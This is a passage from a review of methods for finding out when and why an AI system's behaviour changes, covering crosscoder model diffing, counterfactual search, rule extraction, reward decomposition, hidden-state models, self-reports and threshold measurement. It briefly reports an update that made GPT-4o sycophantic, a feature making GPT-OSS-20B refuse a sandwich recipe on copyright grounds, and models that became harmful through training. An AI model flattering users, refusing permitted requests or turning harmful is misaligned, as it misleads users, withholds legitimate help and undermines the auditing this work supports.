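Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that model diffing, which compares the internal representations of two models to find what differs between them, might have flagged the GPT-4o update before its release. Testers who compare outputs have to think of the right question in advance, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Model diffing can find a difference without such a question.

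At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network represents more concepts than the list has numbers. To try to separate these concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them. Researchers then interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

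Two separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare, because feature number 500 in one has nothing to do with feature number 500 in the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note that they labelled preliminary, introduced the crosscoder, which can learn one dictionary for both models. In the version that Kassem and colleagues describe, the old model's activations $a_1$ and the new model's activations $a_2$ on the same text produce a single set of feature strengths $z$, from which the crosscoder rebuilds both:

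$$z=\mathrm{BatchTopK}\!\left(\frac{E_1a_1+E_2a_2}{2}\right),\qquad \hat a_1=D_1z,\qquad \hat a_2=D_2z$$

BatchTopK keeps the strongest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the encoders $E$ and the decoders $D$ to make the total error small:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert a_1-\hat a_1\rVert^2+\lVert a_2-\hat a_2\rVert^2$$

Each feature $i$ ends up with two decoder vectors, $d_{1,i}$ for the old model and $d_{2,i}$ for the new one. To judge whether it belongs to one model, researchers compare their lengths:

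$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_{2,i}\rVert}{\lVert d_{1,i}\rVert+\lVert d_{2,i}\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, while a value near 1 means it is specific to the new model and a value near 0 to the old one. If the feature's vector has length 0.1 in the old model and 0.9 in the new one, $R_i$ is 0.9. The score ignores the directions of the two vectors. It would also probably miss the assistant's learned change, because training altered only the constant $b$, and the signal that carries the workload score is the same in both versions.

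The score also produces false positives. Kassem and colleagues cite earlier work on crosscoders that kept features sparse by penalising their strength. This penalty can shrink a feature's vector to almost nothing in a model that still represents the concept, or split one shared concept into two features that each look specific to one model. BatchTopK is meant to avoid these errors. Someone looking for a change would most want to read the features specific to one model, but Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, another preliminary note, that these features are difficult to interpret because they tend to be active on many inputs and mix several meanings.

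### When a difference is a cause

A real difference between two models may be unrelated to the behaviour in question. If most of last week's flights took place at night, the new assistant may have a stronger feature for darkness even though the new limit came entirely from refusals in daylight. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers have to change it and see what the model does.

They can do this by steering or ablation. Steering adds the feature's direction to the old model's activations, and if the new behaviour appears, the feature is enough to produce it. Ablation removes the feature from the new model, and if the behaviour disappears, it depends on the feature. Random directions of the same size are a useful control, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the network's output. Successful steering also doesn't prove that training produced the behaviour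 through that feature, because different internal changes can produce the same behaviour.

Kassem and colleagues applied these tests to ten language models to which researchers had deliberately taught one narrow behaviour, such as a false fact or risky financial advice. Ordinary crosscoders do badly here. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and features that help to rebuild common text in both models take most of the places. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80 percent of the dictionary for features that the models need not share, and adds a second error term that makes these features account for the difference between the models:

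$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\lVert(a_2-a_1)-(D_2-D_1)z_\Delta\rVert^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ contains only the features in the reserved part. The method also has each model answer general prompts, then runs both models on all the answers. This reveals small differences between the models even if no one knows what the training was about.

One of the models had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. The original model disagreed with this claim, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues steered it with the feature they had found. Steering in the opposite direction restored the correct answer. For models trained on bad advice, steering induced harmful answers in the original model more strongly than it suppressed them in the retrained one. A feature that can produce a behaviour may therefore be less useful for suppressing it.

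| Method | Models, out of ten, with at least one feature that passed the tests |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| Standard crosscoder, 200 active features | 4 or 5 |
| Standard crosscoder, 400 active features | 4 |

(The paper gives both figures for the third method in different places.) Ten out of ten is a good result, but a method with a true success rate of about 75 percent could also produce it, and several of the ten models are similar to one another.

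The paper reports these results as a false-positive rate of zero for Delta-Crosscoder and 40 to 60 percent for the others. It counts a false positive when a method finds no working feature for a model, which most people would call a miss. A false positive usually means a flagged feature that has no effect. The researchers tested the three highest-ranked features for each model, and in most settings only the first affected the behaviour. By the usual definition, up to two in three of the flagged features were false positives, though checking three features per model isn't a great burden.

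They also ran the method on two identical copies of a model. Every feature in the reserved part scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false difference. This is a fairly easy test, because the activations of identical models don't differ. A harder test would compare the original model with a control model trained on harmless text.

### Comparing different architectures

A company's next model is often a new design rather than a retrained copy of the last one. For such cases, Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the crosscoder's dictionary into three parts, one for each model and one that both share. A feature in the first model's part can't help rebuild the second model's activations, so the crosscoder enforces the separation that $R_i$ only estimates afterwards. In a standard crosscoder that compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features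 most specific to Llama had an average score of 0.89, so they retained some connection to Qwen.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It found more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but generally produced more false positives too. They consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, since a person can check a false positive but not a feature the method missed. That seems right as long as the list stays short enough to check. In the real models, most of the features in the separate parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

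Some of the features changed the model's behavior when they were turned up or down. In Qwen, the method found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Turning it up made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and turning it down made the model give a more truthful answer where it had previously refused. Doing the same in Llama had almost no effect. In a second comparison, the method found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. With the feature turned up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had not known about this difference beforehand, so it is better evidence for the method than the political features, which they had expected from earlier work.

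The findings partly depend on chance. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen three times from different random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two of the runs. An engineer who runs the method once and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the models are alike. The method can also work poorly for comparing a model with its own retrained version, which is the more common case after an update. It doesn't trace a feature to its origin either, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the developers trained these behaviours on purpose or whether they came from something in the data.

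### Following features through training

Comparing two finished models leaves out what happened between them, and several methods try to fill this gap. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take a dictionary trained on the original model and train it further to see how its features change with fine-tuning. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to a series of snapshots from a model's initial training.

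*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* uses a simpler design. The researchers saved 13 checkpoints, or copies, of a small language model during 600 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all of them together and then froze it, so that each of its 12,288 features had the same meaning at every checkpoint. A feature's drift is the change in its average activation $\bar a_f$ from the first checkpoint to the last:

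$$\Delta_f=\bar a_f(T)-\bar a_f(0)$$

The change looked smooth across the checkpoints, and most of it was in about ten features and near the output. The study mainly examined layer 27 of the 28-layer model, where the largest drift was more than four times the largest in layer 6. Delta-Crosscoder normally analyzes a single middle layer, so it might miss much of a change like this one, although the narrow training it was built for may affect different layers.

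The change may not have been smooth. About 86 percent of the total strengthening of features happened within the first 50 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 50 steps, so a sudden jump between the first two checkpoints would look the same as a gradual climb. The dictionary also left slightly more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the study can't show what happened in that part.

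The strengthened features mostly responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks that set off formulas, and some of the weakened ones to the objects and units in a problem. To see whether the strengthened features caused the improvement, the researchers added them to the original model:

| | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
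| Original model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the effect of training on the format, and random directions did not show the same peak. The differences in the middle column are within the margin of error. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of steering because the table shows the best of four strengths. At twice that strength, the model got almost nothing right.

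A separate set of features, for arithmetic, gave the opposite result. The trained model's accuracy depended on them, but strengthening them in the original model was not enough to match the trained one. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on school-level maths problems from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing a comparable set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Forcing the arithmetic features up in the original model raised its accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. The trained model keeps these features active while it writes an answer, whereas in the original they fade, and a constant increase apparently can't reproduce that.

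Other training methods changed many of the same features in the same direction, though the correlation between their patterns of drift was moderate, averaging 0.42. Formatting features also strengthened in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Ablation tests on those larger models were inconclusive, so the clear evidence that particular features cause the behaviour comes from the smallest size, 1.5 billion parameters.

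## Finding the conditions that trigger a switch

Comparing two versions of a network can show that training changed it, and sometimes which internal feature is involved, but it doesn't produce a list of the conditions under which the system switches from one action to another. When nobody has written the trigger down, people usually start with the log of past decisions.

### Why logs mislead

Suppose nobody knows the workload assistant's rule, and its log covers a thousand short flights. On every flight, the pilot's score rose to about 70 in the climb and fell to about 40 in cruise. The assistant took over in the climb and left the task alone in cruise. At least four rules fit this log:

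| Possible trigger | Score 70 in climb | Score 40 in cruise | Score 70 in cruise | Score 40 in climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 60 | Takes over | Waits | Takes over | Waits |
| Climb | Takes over | Waits | Waits | Takes over |
| Both together | Takes over | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Either one | Takes over | Waits | Takes over | Takes over |

The log contains only the first two situations, in which all four rules agree, so another thousand flights of the same kind would not help distinguish the rules. Two simulator trials would show which rule the system follows, one with a score of 70 in cruise and one with a score of 40 in the climb. Each trial changes only one of the two conditions.

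A tester who starts from a takeover and undoes one condition at a time can still miss the rule if either condition alone is enough to trigger a takeover. The assistant keeps taking over when the tester only lowers the score, and also when the tester only switches the flight phase to cruise, so neither condition seems to matter. The tester can find the rule only by changing both together.

In most real logs, one of the two conditions sometimes occurs without the other. But if the score was high in cruise on only three of the thousand flights, the answer depends on those three, and the actual trigger may be whatever made cruise so busy, perhaps an engine problem. The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so researchers have written programs that search for the informative ones.

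### Searching for a nearby situation with a different decision

Much of this work concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining such agents and notes that comparatively few use counterfactuals. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a Python library with four counterfactual methods for these agents.

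Three of the methods are variants of RACCER, which tries out sequences of actions in a simulator until it reaches a counterfactual, a situation where the agent would decide differently. A counterfactual that could be reached only through many unlikely actions and a chance event would explain little to a user, so RACCER selects for three properties. Reachability is the number of actions between the original situation and the new one, and fewer is better. Fidelity is how likely the agent would be to take that path under its own policy. Certainty is how reliably the actions lead to the new situation when chance plays a part.

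The basic variant searches a tree of possible action sequences. The other two, Advance and Rewind, use an evolutionary algorithm, which in EARL's test improved a population of 100 candidates over 24 generations. Advance works forward from the present to find what could still change the decision. Rewind goes back several steps and replays them with different actions to find what would have changed it. If the assistant has two thresholds and still holds the task at a score of 50, Rewind suits the pilot's question because the reason is in what happened earlier.

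All three variants change only the agent's own actions, so they can reveal a trigger such as the pilot's heart rate only if the simulator happens to change it. They may also fail to separate conditions that always occur together. For example, if the simulator faithfully reproduces the thousand flights, high scores will again occur only in the climb.

The fourth method, GANterfactual-RL, needs no simulator. It groups recorded situations by what the agent did, then trains a neural network to turn a situation from one group into a similar one that belongs in another.

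Gajcin and colleagues tested all four methods on a simulated bike-sharing system modelled on New York's. The agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations to prevent shortages. The researchers chose 100 of 306 simulated situations, picking ones in which the best and worst actions differed greatly in value. Each method found a counterfactual for 99 percent of them.

| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible results | Features that differ from the original |
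|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 0.001 s | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191.2 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 34.82 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 70.66 s | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL is fast only after 14 to 16 hours of preparation (the paper gives two figures). Including that preparation, it takes less time than Advance only after roughly 1,400 to 1,700 explanations. If the agent keeps learning, someone would probably have to repeat the preparation after each update, so the method may never save time. "Plausible" meant only that a result respected three limits, such as a station not holding more bikes than it has room for. RACCER's results come from the simulator, so they respect these limits automatically.

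The 99 percent includes any change in the action, presumably even sending eight bikes instead of nine, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The last column matters more for finding a trigger. Each situation has 38 features, so even the best method changed about 12 on average. Any one of these, or a combination, could have flipped the decision, and a tester would still have to change them separately to find out. The evaluation didn't include users, so it is unknown whether the explanations help people.

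### Mapping where the decision stays the same

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, describe a method that edits the description of a situation directly, whether or not the environment could produce it. For STACHE, a score of 70 in cruise is just another input to try. It measures the distance between two situations $s$ and $s'$ by adding up the differences in their numerical features and counting the categories that differ:

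$$d(s,s')=\sum_{j\ \text{numerical}}|x_j-x'_j|+\sum_{j\ \text{categorical}}\mathbb{1}(x_j\neq x'_j)$$

The program starts from a given situation and checks what the policy does in every situation one step away. If the policy takes the same action as at the start, the program adds that situation to what the paper calls the robustness region and continues the search from there. If the action differs, the situation is on the region's boundary. The boundary situations closest to the start are the minimal counterfactuals. Every answer is exact because the program queries the policy itself rather than a surrogate. The program can also detect the "either one" rule because it keeps searching when single changes have no effect.

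Under its usual rule, the assistant takes over at a score of 65 in cruise. Changing the phase to approach stops the takeover in one step, while lowering the score to 60 stops it in five, so STACHE would return the phase change as the minimal counterfactual. If the score were recorded in bands of ten, both changes would take one step. The nearest trigger therefore depends partly on the choice of units, and a tester is better off examining the whole boundary.

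Elashkin and Grumberg used the method to follow a learning agent that drives a simulated taxi. In one situation, where the taxi was standing at its passenger's location, the untrained agent tried to drive north into a wall, and would have done the same throughout a region of 9 situations. Halfway through training and at the end, it picked up the passenger, and the region contained 3 situations that differed only in the destination, which should not affect whether to pick someone up. In a second situation, where the taxi had to drive to its passenger, the half-trained agent went the wrong way, and any single change to the situation altered its decision. The fully trained agent went the right way throughout a region of 125 situations.

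The paper concludes that regions shrink for actions that demand precision and grow for general navigation. The evidence is thin because it comes from two situations, and the smaller and larger regions belong to different actions. The agent drove north in the 9 situations, and the pickup region had 3 situations both times. The example does show that a small region doesn't by itself indicate a bad decision. In another test, though, the region in which an agent crossing an empty room kept moving forward had only 2 situations, and moving the agent one cell up made it turn. This small region suggests a fragile rule, because the task has no obvious need for such precision.

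STACHE needs discrete situations and a policy that always responds to the same input in the same way. The search also grows quickly with each step. If all 38 features of the bike-sharing system were whole numbers, there would be 76 situations one step away, 2,888 two steps away and about 73,000 three steps away. A shortened version stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals, but then the tester doesn't see the rest of the boundary.

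### Extracting rules from an agent's behaviour

A tester may want a rule that covers many situations, not only those close to a single one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) derives such rules from records of what an agent did. A person first lists the conditions that the rules may use. A program then looks for the shortest set of rules that produces the recorded action in each situation and none of the alternatives. In a simulated warehouse where two robots fetch requested shelves, one rule was to move forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

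This is easy to read, but someone has to think of the right conditions beforehand. If the list for the workload assistant leaves out stored refusals, no rule can include them. The program also learns only from logs, so it can't separate conditions that always occur together. Given the thousand short flights, it would probably return "climb" instead of "score above 60" because the rule is shorter, even though both fit the log equally well.

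Veronese and colleagues check the rules using the activation rate, which is the share of the agent's actions that the rules predict. In the warehouse, the rate rose from about 8 percent early in training to almost 30 percent at the end, so the final rules still missed about 70 percent of the robots' actions. They predicted loading a shelf better than turning, probably because a robot can turn right in several ways, such as by turning left three times. The activation rate can also make a rule look better than it is. The rule "always take over" would score 100 percent for takeovers, because the rate ignores the times when the rule predicts a takeover and the agent does something else.

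The paper gives two measures for comparing rules from different stages of training. Syntactic distance is the share of conditions for an action that appear in only one of the two sets of rules. Semantic distance is how often the two sets lead to different actions in the same situations. If the assistant's limit moves from 60 to 70, the syntactic distance for takeovers is 1, the maximum, because no rule has the same wording in both sets. If 5 percent of the test situations have scores between 60 and 70, the semantic distance is only about 0.05, which better describes what the pilot would experience.

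Both distances kept changing after the robots' rewards had levelled off. Veronese and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies were still evolving, which would fit the churn that Schaul and colleagues measured in game-playing agents. But the rules miss most of the robots' actions, so they could also have changed because the program fitted them differently to each batch of records, as probably happened with the mined rules for loan offers.

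A designer can avoid extraction by training a policy that is already readable, such as a short decision tree. Saulières lists 54 works that do this and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy, though the goal of some of the 54 was better performance, not explanation.

### Reward decomposition

Some agents can show what they expect to gain from each action, broken down by reason. In reward decomposition, the designer splits the reward into components $c$, such as safety and comfort, and the agent learns a separate value $Q_c$ for each. The total value of an action $a$ in situation $s$ is their sum, and the agent picks the action with the highest total:

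$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the workload assistant has these values for a pilot at a score of 65:

| | Safety | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Wait | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

An ordinary agent would have only the totals, which favour taking over by 0.5. The components show that the assistant predicts the takeover will annoy the pilot but takes over anyway for safety. They also show that the assistant would wait if either the safety value of taking over fell below 4.5 or its comfort value fell below −3.5, with nothing else changed.

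The 4.5 is an amount of expected reward, which a pilot can't observe. To find a condition the pilot can watch for, a tester changes the situation and checks how the components change. If changing the phase to approach lowers the safety value of a takeover to 4.2 and doesn't change the other values, the approach is a trigger and acts through the safety component.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents of this type with one neural network that has a separate output for each reward component. Each output learns only from its own component. They credit Van Seijen and colleagues (2017) with introducing this design to make learning more efficient, and Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) with proposing it for explanation. The values come from the agent's own decision process, so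 the explanation doesn't depend on how well a surrogate imitates the agent. However, the designer has to split the reward before training, which isn't possible if the only reward is −1 for a refused takeover.

Septon and colleagues tested whether people can use the components. In one study, 127 people judged which goals simulated drivers gave the most weight, such as speed or staying in the right lane. In another, 159 people did the same for agents that play Pacman. Some participants saw bars showing the components for selected situations, and others saw only videos. The bars significantly improved people's judgements in both studies. When a driver gave speeding up only slightly more weight than changing lanes, participants who saw bars for the situations where the choice of action mattered most were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for bars from ordinary situations,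 26 percent for videos of the situations that mattered most and 18 percent for videos of ordinary ones. The groups were small, and given the margins of error, only the 18 percent result is clearly different from the 55 percent.

The researchers acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, since participants had to rank the same components that the bars displayed. The studies also didn't test whether participants could predict when a driver would change lanes, which is different from knowing that it values speed.

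### Inferring hidden strategies

If a tester has only a log and can't query the system, a statistical model can look for stretches of time in which the system seems to follow different rules. Neuroscientists use such a model, the GLM-HMM, to study animals. It assumes that the animal is always in one of a few hidden states and that each state has its own rule for turning inputs into choices. For the workload assistant, with inputs $x_t$ and hidden state $z_t$ at time $t$, it would be:

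$$P(\text{takeover}_t\mid z_t=k)=\sigma(w_k\cdot x_t),\qquad P(z_{t+1}=j\mid z_t=i)=A_{ij}$$

$w_k$ holds the input weights in state $k$, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the assistant's logistic rule, and $A_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Fitting the model to a log gives the rule for each state and an estimate of when the system switched states. The tester can then look at what else changed at those moments.

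In *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, researchers applied the model to mice that chose left or right according to which side had more cues. The inputs included the cues, the previous choice and whether it had earned a reward. To choose the number of states, they fitted the model to about 80 percent of the sessions and checked how well it predicted the rest. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links such states to how alert the mice were. The experimenters put the mice on a running wheel and left long gaps between trials, so that alertness, the suspected trigger, ranged from drowsy to highly aroused. They didn't set it directly. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* extends the approach to the causes of the switches.

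The model can also find states that don't exist. Suppose the assistant's threshold rises steadily from 60 to 70 over a hundred flights. The best one-state model has a threshold of about 65, which is wrong by 2.5 points on average. A two-state model can use 62.5 for the first fifty flights and 67.5 for the rest, which halves the average error. The two-state model would therefore predict randomly chosen flights better, but it would show a sudden switch around flight 50 that never happened.

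Leaving out an input can have a similar effect. If the tester gives the model the workload score but not the flight phase, the fitted model will probably have one state in which the assistant responds to the score and another, which is really the approach phase, in which the assistant never takes over. The tester could discover this by adding the phase as an input and refitting the model, because the extra state would no longer improve the predictions.

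*Diurnal rhythms of choice* reports that, in rats, a different hidden-state model produced states similar to those from the GLM-HMM. This is some evidence that the states don't depend on the exact form of the decision rule. But both models assume that behaviour jumps between a few fixed states, so both would probably represent a gradual change as a jump.

### Asking the system

Asking a language model about its own behaviour would be far easier than any of these searches if its answers were reliable. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. When asked, the models described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although the training examples contained no such descriptions. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers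 later found similar self-descriptions when they induced the risky behaviour by activation steering alone.

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can also report exact weights. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth's choice of a flat. Each character gave random weights to five attributes, such as ceiling height, and these weights never appeared in the training data. The researchers worked out each model's actual weights from new choices it made, then asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute.

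| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The controls are good. The models couldn't have guessed random weights by common sense, as the first row confirms, or inferred them from their earlier choices, which were in other conversations. The further training used different characters from the test, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. The training also improved their reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for less than a third of the variation in the actual weights.

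A system's reports can also lag behind its behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models. The two studies share an author, so this isn't an independent replication. Early in training, the largest model's choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. If this holds more widely, a person who asks a system about its rule soon after an update may get a wrong answer even though the system already follows the new rule.

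Smaller models learned the choices about as well, but their reports never became accurate. For two of them, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation was negative, so their reports tended to be the opposite of the preferences they had learned. A 14-billion-parameter model's reports were also inaccurate when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but were much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if training stores it early enough in the network for the parts that produce the report to use it.

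They also propose a way to recognise models that report accurately without checking their answers. They measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which for reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 accurate models and 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. But they had built every accurate model on the later training checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier checkpoint. Because accuracy and checkpoint varied together, as workload and climb did in the flight log, the measure may partly detect the checkpoint.

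Researchers also disagree about what an accurate report means. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that real introspection requires information that isn't available from the input, and internal representations of the model's other representations. They show that models can pass some well-known introspection tests without meeting these conditions. On one test, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls, but note that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. For someone looking for a trigger, a correct stored fact is just as useful, but it could become outdated when the model's behaviour changes.

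Results outside this experimental design are much weaker. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or misuse a tool. Across nine evaluations, the predictions barely correlated with actual behaviour (0.04). Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself gave 0.28. The predictions therefore seem to describe how AI systems usually behave. More capable models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

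A change in a model's answers about itself may still indicate that its behavior has changed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful through training described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back after corrective training. The effect was clear for models trained on trivia and less consistent for models trained on code. A broad self-rating like this could prompt someone to investigate, but it doesn't show what triggers a switch.

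How a person asks may matter too. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes models trained to leave certain ingredients out of recipes. Training raised compliance from 4 to 90 percent, but the models became worse at listing their constraints, and their average score fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The paper attributes this to a difficulty with listing constraints on request rather than a general loss of access to the constraints, because the models' own reports about individual ingredients were more accurate than a classifier using their internal signals. An engineer who asks a language-model assistant for everything that stops it from taking over may therefore get a list that leaves out the approach. Asking whether the approach matters may work better, and the engineer could check the answer with two simulator runs at a score of 65, one in cruise and one on approach.

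## Measuring where the threshold lies

Once a tester knows that the workload score triggers the takeover, they can use simulator runs to find the score at which the assistant switches. The number of runs needed depends mostly on whether the assistant always does the same thing at the same score.

### Bisection

If it does, the tester can try the middle of the range, keep the half in which the switch must lie, and repeat. This is called bisection. With the limit at 60, the search goes as follows:

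| Probe | Score tried | Result | Switch lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Waits | 50 and 100 |
| 2 | 75 | Takes over | 50 and 75 |
| 3 | 62.5 | Takes over | 50 and 62.5 |
| 4 | 56.25 | Waits | 56.25 and 62.5 |
| 5 | 59.38 | Waits | 59.38 and 62.5 |
| 6 | 60.94 | Takes over | 59.38 and 60.94 |
| 7 | 60.16 | Takes over | 59.38 and 60.16 |

After $n$ probes the remaining range is $100/2^n$ points wide, so seven probes narrow it to 0.78 points.

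Bisection assumes that there is only one switching point. If the assistant also ignored scores above 90 because they suggest a faulty sensor, bisection would miss this second switch. Testing every tenth score first would reveal it in 11 runs.

### Fitting a curve to a noisy switch

Now suppose the assistant takes over with probability $p(w)$, instead of whenever $p(w)$ exceeds one half. With a slope of 0.2 and a midpoint of 60, it takes over in about 12 percent of runs at a score of 50. One such run at the start of a bisection would confine the rest of the search to the wrong half. The chance that all seven probes give the "right" answer is about 5 percent.

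The tester has to run many trials at various scores and fit a curve to the results. Psychologists who study perception use this one, called the psychometric function:

$$\psi(w)=\gamma+(1-\gamma-\lambda)\,\sigma\big(s(w-m)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint and $s$ is the slope. The guess rate $\gamma$ is how often the assistant takes over at very low scores, and the lapse rate $\lambda$ is how often it fails to take over at very high ones. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024) applies this kind of function to both an AI classifier and human experts.

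Leaving out the lapse rate can distort the other estimates. If a software timeout blocks one takeover at a score of 95, a curve with no lapses and a slope of 0.2 gives that event a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so the fitting program will flatten the curve to accommodate it. With a lapse rate, "threshold" can also refer to two different scores. When $\lambda=0.1$ and $\gamma=0$, the curve's midpoint is still 60, but the assistant takes over in half of all runs at about 61.1.

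The slope matters to the pilot as much as the midpoint. At a slope of 0.2, the takeover probability rises from 10 to 90 percent between scores of 49 and 71, so a stated threshold of 60 is a poor guide to what will happen on any single flight. At a slope of 2, the same rise occurs between 58.9 and 61.1.

The tester should also report the uncertainty. If the slope is known, there are no guesses or lapses, and every trial takes place exactly at the threshold, the standard error of the midpoint after $n$ trials is:

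$$\text{standard error}=\frac{2}{s\sqrt n}=\frac{10}{\sqrt n}\ \text{points}$$

The tester needs about 384 trials to get a 95 percent confidence interval of one point either way, compared with seven for a sharp switch.

### Choosing the next probe

The tester doesn't know in advance where the threshold is. Spreading trials evenly from 0 to 100 is safe but wasteful, because the assistant almost always waits at 20 and almost always takes over at 95. For this rule, locating the midpoint equally well takes about five times as many evenly spread trials as trials placed near the threshold.

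Adaptive testing uses the results so far to place each new probe. The simplest version is a staircase, which lowers the score a little after each takeover and raises it after each trial without one, so that the probes gather around the 50 percent point. A Bayesian version starts with a probability for each possible combination of threshold and slope. Before each trial, it calculates which available score would reduce the uncertainty most on average. It then tests that score and uses the result to update the probabilities.

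*Bayesian adaptive design for neural recruitment curves* (2026) tested such a method on curves relating stimulus strength to the size of a muscle's response. The method estimated thresholds better than evenly spread trials did, and as well as ML-PEST, an older adaptive method. It also predicted the rest of the curve better than ML-PEST and about as well as evenly spread trials. The paper defines the threshold as the point where the response first rises above its baseline, rather than the midpoint. A pilot who wants to know when a takeover first becomes possible may prefer that definition too.

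The best scores to probe depend on what the tester wants to measure. At the midpoint, the takeover probability is one half for any slope, so probes there reveal nothing about the slope. The best probes for measuring the slope alone are about 12 points either side of the midpoint, at 48 and 72. Measuring the guess and lapse rates requires probes at the extremes. *ALINE* (2025) presents a neural network trained in advance to choose probes. When the goal was to measure the threshold and slope, its probes clustered near the estimated threshold, and it was about as accurate as existing methods. When the goal was to measure the guess and lapse rates, the established method QUEST+ did less well than ALINE because it kept choosing probes suited to the threshold and slope. Psi-marginal, another older method, lets the tester choose which parameters to target. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design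 with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) configures it to target only the threshold and slope.

In a live experiment, a Bayesian method has to finish its calculation between trials. *Active Inference with People* (2026) notes that such methods are sometimes too slow for this or take a lot of work to program. For a simulator test of the assistant, a staircase followed by an ordinary curve fit would probably be good enough.

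### The cost of detecting a moved threshold

Suppose the threshold may have moved from 60 to 63.7, the effect of a single refusal at the large learning rate used earlier. If both versions switch sharply, one run of each at a score of 62 settles the matter. If they are noisy with a slope of 0.2, the takeover probability at 62 falls only from $p_1=0.599$ to $p_2=0.418$. The standard formula for the number of trials per version is:

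$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 116$$

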